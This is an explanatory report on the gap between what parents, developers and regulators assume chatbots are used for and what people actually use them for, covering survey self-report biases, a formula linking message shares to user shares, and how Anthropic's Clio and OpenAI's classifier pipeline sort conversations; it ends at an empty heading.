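# What overseers assume chatbots are used for, and what people use them for

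## Who oversees chatbots, and how use is counted

Chatbots are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. The best known are general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use for homework, code, recipes, medical questions and sometimes company. Companion apps are a separate kind of product, sold for friendship, romance or role-play with a chatbot character. The people who set limits on both kinds rarely see the conversations, so they rely on beliefs about what other people type.

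Some of those beliefs are wrong. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey by the polling company YouGov of 557 parents and 539 teenagers in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. In the survey, 20% of parents named companionship as something teenagers use AI for, while 5% of teenagers reported using it that way. These figures are not directly comparable, because parents were not estimating how many teenagers do this, and the 5% includes only teenagers who were willing to tell a pollster. Even so, parents and teenagers disagree widely about how teenagers use AI.

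### Who sets the limits

In this report, an overseer is anyone who sets or enforces limits on chatbot use. Parents decide whether a child may have an account, which controls to switch on, and whether to ask about the conversations or read them. But in the four-country survey, 75% of parents said they knew only a little or nothing about the safety features in AI products that teenagers might use, while 18% said they knew a lot or some.

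Developers make decisions that affect every user. They write rules for how a model should behave, train the model to follow them, choose what to test before release and add product features such as reminders to take a break. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes all of these steps for conversations involving psychosis, suicide or emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company already had baseline safety measures for suicide and self-harm, and it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models.

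Regulators and legislators decide which products a legal duty covers and what a company must do to meet it. Some of their rules depend on a product's intended purpose, the use for which someone offers it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, regulates as medical devices certain tools intended to help physicians make decisions, and OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) urges the agency to say how it classifies AI services. Regulators also collect evidence. For the European Commission's *Eurobarometer survey on teen's screen use and mental health* (2026), interviewers asked 26,297 teenagers and 12,750 parents across the EU about screens and social media, not chatbots in particular.

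All three groups depend on use assumptions, which are beliefs about who uses a chatbot and for what, whether stated or built into a rule or a test. A statement of purpose can easily become one. For example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection" in a post that also measured how often people seek those things from it. The sentence may well describe the design accurately, but it becomes a use assumption once someone concludes from it that few people use Claude this way and that nobody needs to test for such use.

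Other assumptions about use go unstated. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until its safety researchers joined a team at M.I.T. Together they analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a monthlong study of 981 people. A developer that leaves attachment out of its tests without first studying it is in effect assuming that it is rare or harmless, even if its staff believe otherwise.

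### Users, messages, conversations and time

Checking a use assumption means counting something, and the choice of unit can change the answer many times over.

A "user" is usually an account or a browser, counted over some period. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. According to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, the company counted logged-in users by their credentials and everyone else by browser cookies. A person who has two accounts or clears cookies could therefore count twice. It is unclear whether the 1.2 billion figure was calculated the same way.

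User counts also depend on the period they cover. A product's monthly users outnumber its weekly users, and the people who have ever tried it outnumber both. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* counts adults who say they ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. OpenAI's health report counts people who asked about healthcare in a given week, so neither figure can confirm or refute the other. Some figures also leave out groups of users. The usage shares in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* cover only users over 18 who were active in the previous seven days, so they don't measure children's use.

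A message is whatever a person sends at one time. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regular release on what people do with ChatGPT, samples messages from individual accounts and excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In a count of messages, someone who sends two hundred has two hundred times the weight of someone who sends one.

A conversation is a thread of messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) defines it as a single ChatGPT session, one page in the app. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined the histories of 300 frequent users in the United States and Europe and found that conversations averaged six turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply), though length varied very widely. A one-line translation request and an evening spent confiding in the chatbot each count as one conversation, so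 uses that run long make up a larger share of messages than of conversations.

Time is the hardest unit to interpret. OpenAI reported in *Accelerating the next phase of AI* that ChatGPT had six times the monthly visits and sessions of the next largest AI app, but only four times the time spent. Conversation records are a poor measure of time spent. The conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected lasted 16.6 hours on average, for about six turns each, which makes sense only if the count runs from the first message to the last and includes nights and days away from the conversation.

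### From a share of messages to a share of people

Providers tend to publish shares of messages or conversations. Parents and legislators mostly want to know about people. An identity connects the two:

**m = a × b × k**

Here *m* is a use's share of all messages, *a* is the share of users who use a chatbot that way at least once in the period, and *b* is the share of those users' messages devoted to it. The last term, *k*, is how many messages those users send relative to the average user, so *k* = 2 means they send twice as many.

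Suppose a product has *N* users who send an average of *V* messages each, or *NV* in total. A fraction *a* of the users have the use in question, they send an average of *kV* messages each, and a fraction *b* of their messages belongs to that use. The use then accounts for *aN* × *kV* × *b* messages. Dividing by *NV* gives its share of all messages, *a* × *b* × *k*. The same formula works for conversations, as long as every term refers to the same unit, period and definition of the use.

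Take a use that makes up 2% of messages, and suppose that the people who make it send an average number of messages (*k* = 1). The share of users then depends entirely on *b*:

| Share of these users' messages devoted to the use (*b*) | Share of users who make it (*a*) | People per billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 20 million |
| 20% | 10% | 100 million |
| 5% | 40% | 400 million |
| 2% | 100% | 1 billion |

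Both "2% of messages" and "four in ten users" can thus be true of the same product in the same week. How a developer should respond depends on *b*. If *b* is 20%, a developer with a billion users has 100 million people who return to this use repeatedly, and it should want to know how its model behaves with the same person over many exchanges. If *b* is 5%, it has 400 million people who occasionally ask about this but mostly ask about other things. A restriction would then affect four in ten users, and a test suite made up only of long, intense conversations would miss most of them.

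The same thing happens with real figures. OpenAI's health report puts healthcare at more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide and says that one in four weekly users asks about it each week. Dividing 5% by 25% gives *b* × *k* = 0.2, so if these users send an average number of messages, about one in five of their messages concerns healthcare. The report's daily figure of more than 40 million people was about 5% of some 800 million weekly users. A reader could understand every number correctly and come away with either "5%" or "a quarter".

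Much rarer uses show a similar ratio. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users (1.5 million people per billion) and 0.03% of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which again makes *b* × *k* about 0.2. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, a ratio of about 0.14, though rounding could change that considerably. The formula cannot be applied to OpenAI's suicide figures because they use different definitions. The share of users (0.15%) covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages (0.05%) covers explicit and implicit indicators of ideation or intent.

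Outsiders can observe *k* less often than the other terms, and there is good reason to doubt that it is close to 1, because message volume is very uneven. Among the 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who gave Roy Chowdhury and Garimella their ChatGPT histories, the mean was 162 conversations and the median was 60, or 37% of the mean. If messages are as unevenly spread as conversations, and *m* stays at 2% and *b* at 20%, then a use found among people like the median user has a *k* of 0.37 and reaches 27% of users. If the people who use chatbots this way send three times the average number of messages, the use reaches about 3%.

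For emotional uses, *k* probably exceeds 1. The New York Times reported that in the study with M.I.T., the heaviest users' conversations had more emotional content. The histories that Karnam and colleagues collected also suggest this. A model labeled 14.2% of all turns as treating ChatGPT as a companion, a category that included a great deal of role-play, but the average participant's share was 5.7% in May 2024 and 9.1% by mid-2025. The share of all turns tends to exceed the average participant's share when the people with the highest shares also send the most messages. The figures cover different periods, so the comparison is only weak evidence. By mid-2025, nearly 70% of participants had at least one such turn in a month, but the researchers had recruited only people with at least 100 past conversations.

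Journalists often report shares of conversations without converting them to shares of users. Anthropic found that 2.9% of Claude conversations were affective, a category covering interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship and romantic or sexual role-play. Iyer (2025), in *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think*, reported this as people turning to Claude for emotional support and personal advice "only 2.9% of the time", and wrote that they rarely seek companionship there. That may be right about conversations, but the share of users could be much larger. If a tenth of the conversations of users who had any affective ones were affective, and those users had as many conversations as the average user, then 29% of users would have had one. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* makes a different mistake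 by describing 6% of a sample of one million Claude conversations as "tens of thousands of people". That number depends on the size of the sample, so it doesn't show how many of Claude's users ask for such advice.

### Wrong about whether, what for and how often

An overseer can be wrong about whether someone uses a chatbot at all. A parent may think a child has no account, or a legislator may write rules for an adult product believing that no children use it. Both are mistakes about how many people use a chatbot, which is a separate question from what they use it for.

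An overseer can also know that someone uses a chatbot but be wrong about what they use it for, which is an error in *a* in the identity. The companionship gap in the four-country survey is an example. Parents named the uses they thought teenagers made of chatbots, and teenagers named their own.

Misjudging how often people use a chatbot is a mistake about *b* and *k*. The survey's 5% could include both a teenager who sought company from a chatbot once last winter and one who does so every night. That difference may matter more than the category of use. In the study with M.I.T., the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most.

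These errors are easy to confuse when survey results are reported. Common Sense Media, the American nonprofit that published the four-country survey, wrote in its press release that parents overestimate "how often" teenagers use AI for companionship. The figures behind that statement show what teenagers use AI for, not how often they use it. A parent could overestimate how many teenagers seek company from a chatbot and also underestimate how much time the few who do spend on it.

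### How researchers find out

Each method suits some questions better than others. In a survey, researchers ask people about their own chatbot use, which produces self-reports, or about someone else's. In a data donation, volunteers export their chat history and give it to researchers, who can then study the same person's messages over months or years. Browsing records come from software on a volunteer's device that logs visits to chatbot sites, usually without the text of the conversations. Public collections such as WildChat contain conversations from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to share them. Karnam and colleagues note that nearly 95% of those users had only one conversation, and that people may behave differently when they know others will read their messages.

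Providers hold the largest records of chatbot use. In a privacy-preserving usage analysis, a provider's software labels or groups conversations and shows people only the totals. Anthropic sampled 4,459,238 Claude conversations for its study of affective use.

Researchers can also check self-reports against chat histories. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 people which roles they gave a chatbot and how often, then compared the answers with the chat histories they donated. The participants had under-reported how much they asked the chatbot to judge or decide personal matters for them.

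## How well people report their own use

Most measures of AI adoption rely on self-reports, and these estimates can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026, *Underreporting of AI use*). Real differences between the people surveyed could explain some of that spread, but probably not a gap as large as 40 points.

### Why self-reports go wrong

People who open a chatbot several times a day don't keep count, so they estimate when a pollster asks. A one-line translation request is also easier to forget than a long conversation about a breakup. Cheng and colleagues asked their participants only about the previous six months because memory is unreliable over longer periods.

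People also read the same question differently. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of academic writing, warns that researchers have little control over how respondents interpret words such as "use" and "authorship". A student who had ChatGPT fix three sentences may or may not count that as using AI on an essay. Even when respondents understand a question, it can miss what the researcher wants to know. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues asked people on Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study there. The researchers point out that a "yes" doesn't show whether the person broke that study's rules.

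Finally, people choose answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. It can affect anonymous surveys too, since some people would rather not admit a habit even to themselves.

A respondent who answers "never" may have forgotten, may not count what they did as chatbot use, or may be embarrassed. The answer looks the same in all three cases, so researchers need a second measure to tell them apart, and that measure usually has its own faults.

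### How much people use chatbots

McKinley and colleagues checked self-reports against browsing records in a study that Dolan (2025) described in *Most people rarely use AI*. They collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students at two institutions and 455 members of the public, more than 14 million page visits in all. AI sites accounted for an average of about 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the public's. Most students rarely visited AI sites, and a small number made most of those visits.

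These percentages probably understate AI use. The data cover only visits in the Chrome browser, so they leave out mobile apps. Visits are also a poor measure of time spent, because an hour-long ChatGPT conversation can take place on one page, while a few minutes of shopping can cover twenty. The study came out in 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much people use chatbots now.

The researchers also asked the members of the public how often they used AI. The answers correlated only moderately with the browsing records, so a person's answer is a weak guide to their recorded use. The correlation doesn't show whether people tend to overstate or understate their use, because it would be perfect even if everyone reported exactly half of their recorded use. Part of the mismatch may also come from gaps in the records. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day, but only on a phone, could answer truthfully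 and still have no AI visits in Chrome. The self-reports may therefore be more accurate than the correlation suggests.

Averages for a group can be more accurate than individual answers, because people who overstate their use offset people who understate it. In *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Voncken (2025) compared survey answers from 24 people willing to donate their data with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. Voncken did not link the answers to the histories, so the comparison is between groups. Sessions on a typical day and minutes per session were similar in both, but the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions per week than the histories contained. With 24 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference, so it is only weak evidence that people accurately report how much they use ChatGPT.

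The two groups differed much more in how they used ChatGPT. The share of people whose typical prompt was a short paragraph was about 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the histories, where one-line prompts were far more common. The median history covered four broad types of task, while the median survey respondent named two. Coding and translation were the types most often missing from the survey answers. One would expect these differences if people remember their longer requests and forget the quick ones.

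### What people use chatbots for

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people know what kind of help they ask for in personal matters. They distinguished "oracle" roles, in which the user wants the chatbot to supply the interpretation, verdict, decision or words, from non-oracle roles, in which the user wants help working it out. Each of four tasks has one role of each kind:

| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
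|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or someone else | Interpreter: says what a feeling or behavior means | Contextualizer: offers several possible explanations |
| Judging whether something is right or reasonable | Evaluator: gives a verdict | Deliberator: sets out considerations without a verdict |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: picks a course of action | Strategist: maps out options |
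| Expressing oneself to others | Ghost-writer: writes the message | Editor: revises the user's own draft |

The researchers recruited through Prolific. Of 932 people who started the intake survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations. Of those, 52 completed the study. They ranked the roles they had used in the past six months by frequency, then uploaded their histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. A classifier built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each message one of the eight roles or none. About 22% received a role, and the rest were factual questions, coding, creative writing and other uses outside the typology.

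Cheng and colleagues found that only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role. Picking one of the eight roles at random would have produced six or seven correct answers. Participants tended to underreport oracle roles and overreport non-oracle ones. When an oracle role was among a participant's three most frequent, the participant had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles. When participants placed a non-oracle role in their top three, it was actually in their bottom three 40% of the time, compared with 12% for oracle roles.

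Ordinary forgetting would not obviously produce such a lopsided result. The researchers checked whether the result came from comparing six months of memory with several years of messages, but the 49% and 19% did not change when they limited the histories to the past six months. Participants may have preferred to see themselves as people who think things through with a chatbot's help, or they may never have noticed how they phrase their requests.

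The researchers also suggest that the participants and the classifier may have understood the roles differently. The survey's wording gives this some support. It described the deliberator role as helping to "get more information to make a judgment", and someone who had looked up facts before a difficult decision could reasonably have said yes to that, but the classifier assigned no role to factual questions. This difference could account for much of deliberator's drop, across all participants, from second in the self-reports to second to last in the messages. It less easily explains why decision-maker, which the survey described as deciding "what I should do", came first in the messages but only third in the self-reports.

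The classifier also made mistakes. In a validation sample, it labeled 30 messages as interpreter requests, but one human annotator agreed with only 9 of those labels and the other with 14. These errors matter most for the finding that 12 of 52 participants were right, because it depends on identifying the exact role. The classifier was better at telling oracle requests from the rest. About 78% of the messages it gave any oracle role also received one from each annotator.

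After seeing a report that charted their use and gave examples from their own messages, 92% of participants agreed that it accurately reflected how they used AI. Two-thirds expressed surprise in their written comments. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" These responses make it less likely that differing definitions explain the whole gap. But they are not a strong check on the classifier, because participants didn't label any messages themselves, and people may readily accept a plausible description of their own behavior. The study provides fairly good evidence that these participants underestimated how often they asked for judgments and decisions, but the size of the error is much less certain. People who had more than 50 conversations and were willing to upload them may also differ from other users.

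The form of a question can affect people's answers as much as their memory does. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the companion app Character.AI. Of these, 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with their chatbot in their own words. Among the 237 people who donated chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a model classified as companionship.

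All three figures could be accurate. Someone who uses the app mainly for entertainment can still call a character a friend, and one conversation was enough to put a donor in the 92.9%. The model also counted some romantic role-play as companionship, although the user may have seen it as writing fiction. An overseer who asks only about people's main reasons for using a chatbot will therefore greatly undercount those who ever seek company from one. In the four-country survey, 5% of teenagers reported companionship, but a different question might have produced a very different figure.

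### Answers chosen to look good

Ling, Kale and Imas looked for social desirability bias among 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. In an anonymous survey, about 60% said they used AI, but about 90% said their peers did. Imas told Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that students most often reported using it zero to one day a week themselves, while their median answer about others was four to five days.

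The method, called indirect questioning, may draw more honest answers because students who are ashamed of using AI have no reason to deny that their friends use it. Since the respondents are one another's peers, the figures for their own use and their peers' use should be about the same if everyone answers accurately, according to the University of Chicago's account of the study. A gap means that students understate their own use, overestimate other people's, or both.

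Imas believes that the true figure is close to 90%, but acknowledges that the researchers had no records of actual use. The main evidence for this view is a second survey, which asked 98 undergraduates to explain the result. Most attributed it to shame or a fear of seeming unable to do the work. But these students were giving their opinions about why other people had answered as they did, and they could be wrong.

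There is also good reason to think that students overestimate how many of their peers use AI. One student in the second survey suggested that a small group of AI users leads everyone else to assume that most students use it. The Hechinger Report notes that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs or have casual sex. AI use is similarly conspicuous, because people notice ChatGPT on a laptop in a lecture hall but don't notice when a student isn't using it.

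The question's wording may also account for some of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, students said whether they believed that "the average student" used AI, and Imas described the question as being about a representative friend. If 60% of students use AI, the average student does use it, and every respondent could truthfully have said so. The 60% and the 90% would then measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that 30% of the students were hiding their use. The wording matters less for the answers about days per week, which also differed widely, so there probably was some misreporting or misperception.

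Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested this more directly in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. They let some of them use AI and gave those students a ChatGPT account, whose logs they later examined. About a week later, they asked those students what they had used AI for.

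| Use by students allowed to use AI | In the ChatGPT logs | Reported a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% |

The students were fairly accurate about whether they had used AI at all. Permission to use it raised use by 66 percentage points in the logs and by 61 points in the students' own reports. They were less accurate about what they had used it for. For every 100 students whose logs showed them asking for an explanation, about 82 reported doing so, compared with about 59 for drafting.

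Social desirability bias would produce this pattern, because having a chatbot draft an essay is more embarrassing than having it explain a concept. The pattern appeared even though the researchers had given permission. But the students underreported editing about as much as drafting, although editing is a milder form of help. Some of them may not have counted a quick request to fix a sentence. The model that classified the logs may also have categorized requests differently than the students did.

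These results don't settle what happened in Chicago. The Middlebury students were describing something they had permission to do, whereas Imas said that some Chicago faculty threaten harsh consequences for using AI. Students have much more reason to lie when they face such threats. The bias might reverse when the incentives do, and Imas expects people to overstate their AI use in workplaces that encourage it.

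Some survey techniques make it easier to tell the truth by hiding each person's answer. In a list experiment, researchers show people several statements and ask only how many are true of them. Some people's list includes the sensitive statement, and others get the same list without it. If the averages are 2.1 with the statement and 1.8 without it, about 30% of people have done the sensitive thing. Sehgal and colleagues used a version of this in July 2026, with 1,996 people answering through lists and 504 answering a direct question.

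Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on the bias, that these techniques can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive. Imas adds that techniques that use a randomizing device to hide answers work less well when people don't want to admit the behavior to themselves.

### Which answers to rely on

People can probably report whether they have used a chatbot at all more reliably than other details of their use, provided that the use is recent and admitting it carries no penalty. A school that bans AI should expect much less reliable answers when it surveys its own students about using it.

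People can also say roughly which ordinary tasks they use chatbots for most. At Middlebury, explaining concepts ranked first in both the logs and the self-reports. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at a liberal arts college, also found a ranking broadly consistent with separate studies of Claude and ChatGPT logs. Because that comparison involves different groups of students, a lot of misreporting could go undetected, but it suggests that embarrassment doesn't distort everything people report. Rankings are less trustworthy when the categories depend on how a person phrased a request, as they did in the study by Cheng and colleagues.

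People's answers about how often they use chatbots are useful for comparing large groups but poor for judging individuals. A parent who asks a teenager "how often do you use it?" will learn something, but a researcher who sorts teenagers into light and heavy users by their answers will misclassify many of them.

Questions about what people would do are less reliable than questions about what they have done. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group of people whether they would use AI for various simple tasks and gave another group the tasks to do, with a chatbot available. The first group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but the second group used it for 47%. For the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. On five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2.3% of people expected to use AI, but between 21% and 54% did. Because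 the groups were separate, this doesn't show that any particular person predicted wrongly, and being in a study with a chatbot at hand may have encouraged people to use it. Still, a developer or legislator shouldn't rely on such predictions to decide which uses will be rare.

Survey answers are least reliable for uses that are personal, embarrassing or hard to define, which are often the ones that overseers most want to know about. If people hide these uses but rarely invent them, the survey figures can be treated as minimums. That assumption is reasonable for common uses but risky for rare ones, because some respondents don't read the questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked people whether they had used AI to fill out the survey itself. Nobody recruited through Prolific said yes, but 38.8% of those recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, did. The researchers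 suspect that random clicking contributed to the high number.

Even a few random answers can distort a small percentage. Suppose that 3% of teenagers seek company from a chatbot, and that 4% of respondents choose "yes" or "no" at random while everyone else answers truthfully. The survey result would then be about 5%, and about two-fifths of the "yes" answers would come from people who answered at random.

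## How providers classify conversations without reading them

Chat logs don't depend on users' memory or honesty, but providers hold far more conversations than people could read, and many contain personal or business secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use language models to sort them. Anthropic's system, Clio, groups similar conversations and then names the groups. OpenAI's pipeline assigns each message to a category that researchers chose beforehand.

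### Clio: groups first, names later

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024). A model then answers a question about each one, such as what the user wanted done. The model is instructed to write at most two sentences and to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns. From then on, Clio works with these summaries instead of the conversations.

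Next, Clio converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each summary to the group with the closest average, recalculates the averages and repeats. There can be thousands of groups. Anthropic doesn't disclose the exact number, because people could use it to work out how much coordinated abuse they could carry out before the abuse formed its own group.

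To name a group, a model reads 50 summaries from it and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a description that distinguish the group. Models also arrange the groups into broader categories, which can hide a lot of detail. One person in the public WildChat collection asked why a team in the game Roblox would want to play ranked matches while the top teams were online. Clio put the question in a group about competitive gaming strategies, but the top-level category was "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment".

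Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes any remaining group whose description contains private information. The whole process cost an estimated $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024.

The researchers tested the privacy protections on 5,000 conversations, using a model to rate how identifiable the text was at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization. So did about 1.5% of the summaries, but none of the group descriptions. The rating model classified about 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. This is good evidence that the descriptions rarely identify anyone, but not a mathematical guarantee, which is hard to give for free-form text.

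Anthropic's staff also read 200 conversations alongside Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left some topics out. If someone mentions a divorce halfway through a long request for help with a spreadsheet, the conversation could therefore end up in a group about spreadsheets. In a separate check of 5,904 group assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there.

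To test the whole system, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, it matched 84%. These figures probably overstate how well Clio finds topics in real conversations, because the researchers gave it the list of topics for this test. When Clio had to devise its own categories, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Conversations written to fit a topic are probably also easier to sort than real ones.

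"Without reading them" applies only to this kind of research on overall use. Anthropic's safety staff also use Clio to find accounts that break the rules, and for this they skip the minimum group sizes and the final audit. A few of them may read conversations that raise suspicion.

### OpenAI's pipeline: labels first

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) introduced OpenAI's pipeline in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI now uses the same method for its regular Signals releases. For the first version of Signals, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month from adults' consumer accounts, and software removed identifying details. A classifier, a model that assigns text to categories, then labeled each message. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, it received up to ten earlier messages as context, because a message such as "make it shorter" means little on its own.

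The classifier uses several sets of instructions to label a message. One is for judging whether the message is probably part of the user's work. Another is for judging whether the user is seeking information, wants a task done, or is doing neither, which counts as "expressing". A third is for choosing among 24 topics, such as translation, cooking, and relationships and personal reflection. If a conversation covers several topics, the classifier must choose the one most relevant to the last message. OpenAI then combines the 24 topics into seven broad ones for publication.

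OpenAI adds random noise to the counts before publishing them. Without it, someone who knew every message in the sample except one could work out that message's label from the totals. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the published results can reveal about any one message. The limit depends on a number called epsilon, which OpenAI set to 2. With epsilon at 2, adding or removing one message changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*² (about 7.4), apart from a tiny probability that the limit fails. A smaller epsilon would give more privacy but require more noise.

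This guarantee applies to each message rather than each person. For two messages from the same person, the limit rises to *e*⁴, or about 55, and it keeps rising with every further message. In practice, heavy users are also protected because very few of anyone's messages end up in the sample.

The noise hardly affects the broad figures. OpenAI's formula implies that the noise has a standard deviation of less than 25 messages in a month's sample of 100,000, and OpenAI reduces it further because it uses only a sample. For a topic with 2,000 messages, random sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 44. The noise and the sampling error both matter more for small groups, such as messages on one topic from one US state. Classifier mistakes are likely to be a much bigger problem for worldwide shares.

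Those mistakes are hard to measure without reading messages. OpenAI states in *How people are using ChatGPT* that its researchers did not read any, so they compared the classifier's labels with human judgments on public WildChat conversations. According to a critique by Thoughtful Technologist, they used only 149 conversations, and the human annotators agreed only moderately about the topic. Their score was 0.46 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If people often disagree about the right label, even an excellent classifier will often disagree with some of them.

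WildChat is also a poor substitute for ordinary ChatGPT use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared it with histories people had donated to them and found it overstated programming by a factor of four to seven. A random sample of 149 would also contain only about three examples of a use that makes up 2% of conversations, far too few to show how often the classifier misses it.

### What each design misses

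Fixed labels suit tracking trends because they stay the same from month to month, but they hide uses that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's list, for example, has no topic for religion. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied both fixed labels and grouping to the same donated conversations, grouping revealed a distinct set of religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan that the labels had scattered across general categories.

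Clio has found things nobody thought to look for, such as a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they were part of a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

Grouping is less useful for tracking trends, because a new sample produces new groups with new names. If a group about loneliness grew from 1% to 2% of conversations, people might be lonelier, or the algorithm might have sorted the conversations differently. Tamkin and colleagues also note that several groups can describe the same behavior, so the size of one group may understate how common a use is. Very rare behavior may not form a group at all.

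A provider can check one classification method against another, as Anthropic did in its study of emotional use. The study first excluded conversations that were mainly about producing content, such as cover letters and social media posts. A classifier then gave each remaining conversation any of six affective labels that fit, such as coaching or companionship. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a check for conversations that these labels missed. Claude separately judged whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of the conversations it judged significant, 86% had received at least one of the six labels.

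Anthropic then used Clio to examine the other 14%. Many of these conversations were about medical information, dreams or poetry, which it had deliberately left out. This is a useful check, but Claude made both judgments. If Claude fails to recognize a certain kind of distress, it would probably miss that distress both times, and the problem would not show up in the 86% figure.

Fixed labels track trends reliably only if the classifier and the definitions stay the same too. In an earlier draft by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, GPT-4o gave each conversation one label for what the user was doing. The share of conversations in which people delegated a task rose from below 20% in early 2023 to between 30% and 35% in late 2025, while expressive conversations remained a small share. For the September 2026 version, they had GPT-5-mini label each user message and gave the conversation its most common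 label. They also defined "expressing" as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and added a category for everything else. In this version, delegation did not grow, and expressive conversations rose from a few percent to about a fifth.

Both versions are based on the same 202,590 conversations, but a reader would have concluded from the draft that people increasingly hand tasks to ChatGPT, and from the later version that they increasingly confide in it.

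### Where a breakup gets counted

Some of the examples in OpenAI's instructions to the classifier show how much depends on the definition of a label:

| Example message | Label | Published topic |
|---|---|---|
| "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do." | Relationships and personal reflection | Self-expression |
| "Give me tips for reducing stress." | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | Practical guidance |
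| "I want you to be my AI girlfriend." | Games and role-play | Self-expression |
| "Compose an apology email to my boss." | Personal writing or communication | Writing |

If someone asks ChatGPT how to get over a breakup, the question could reasonably count as "relationships", "self-care" or "how-to advice". A question about dividing the furniture would probably be "how-to advice", and a request to help word a message to the former partner would be "personal writing". Of these labels, only "relationships" belongs to the self-expression category. "Self-care" and "how-to advice" belong to practical guidance, along with questions about flat tires and skin care.

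Because OpenAI labels each message separately, this conversation could count toward three of its published topics. Anthropic labels whole conversations, so it would probably count this one as interpersonal advice, counseling or both. A developer who wants to know how often people bring breakups to a chatbot would get a much higher figure from Anthropic's method.

OpenAI defines "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without seeking any information or action, so "I can't stop crying since she left, what should I do?" counts as "asking." One of the researchers in the four-country study read 400 conversations that their classifier had labeled as expressive, and nearly all of them also contained a request. OpenAI's category therefore leaves out most of what a parent or legislator would probably call emotional use.

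People often overlook these distinctions when they cite the figures. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* lists the idea that AI is becoming a therapist and companion as a myth, citing the 1.9% of messages that are about relationships and personal reflection and the 0.4% that are games or role-play. But the 1.9% doesn't include requests for help with stress, and it is a share of messages, not of people. The figures show that most messages are about other things, but they don't show that few people treat ChatGPT as a therapist.

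### How errors distort rare uses

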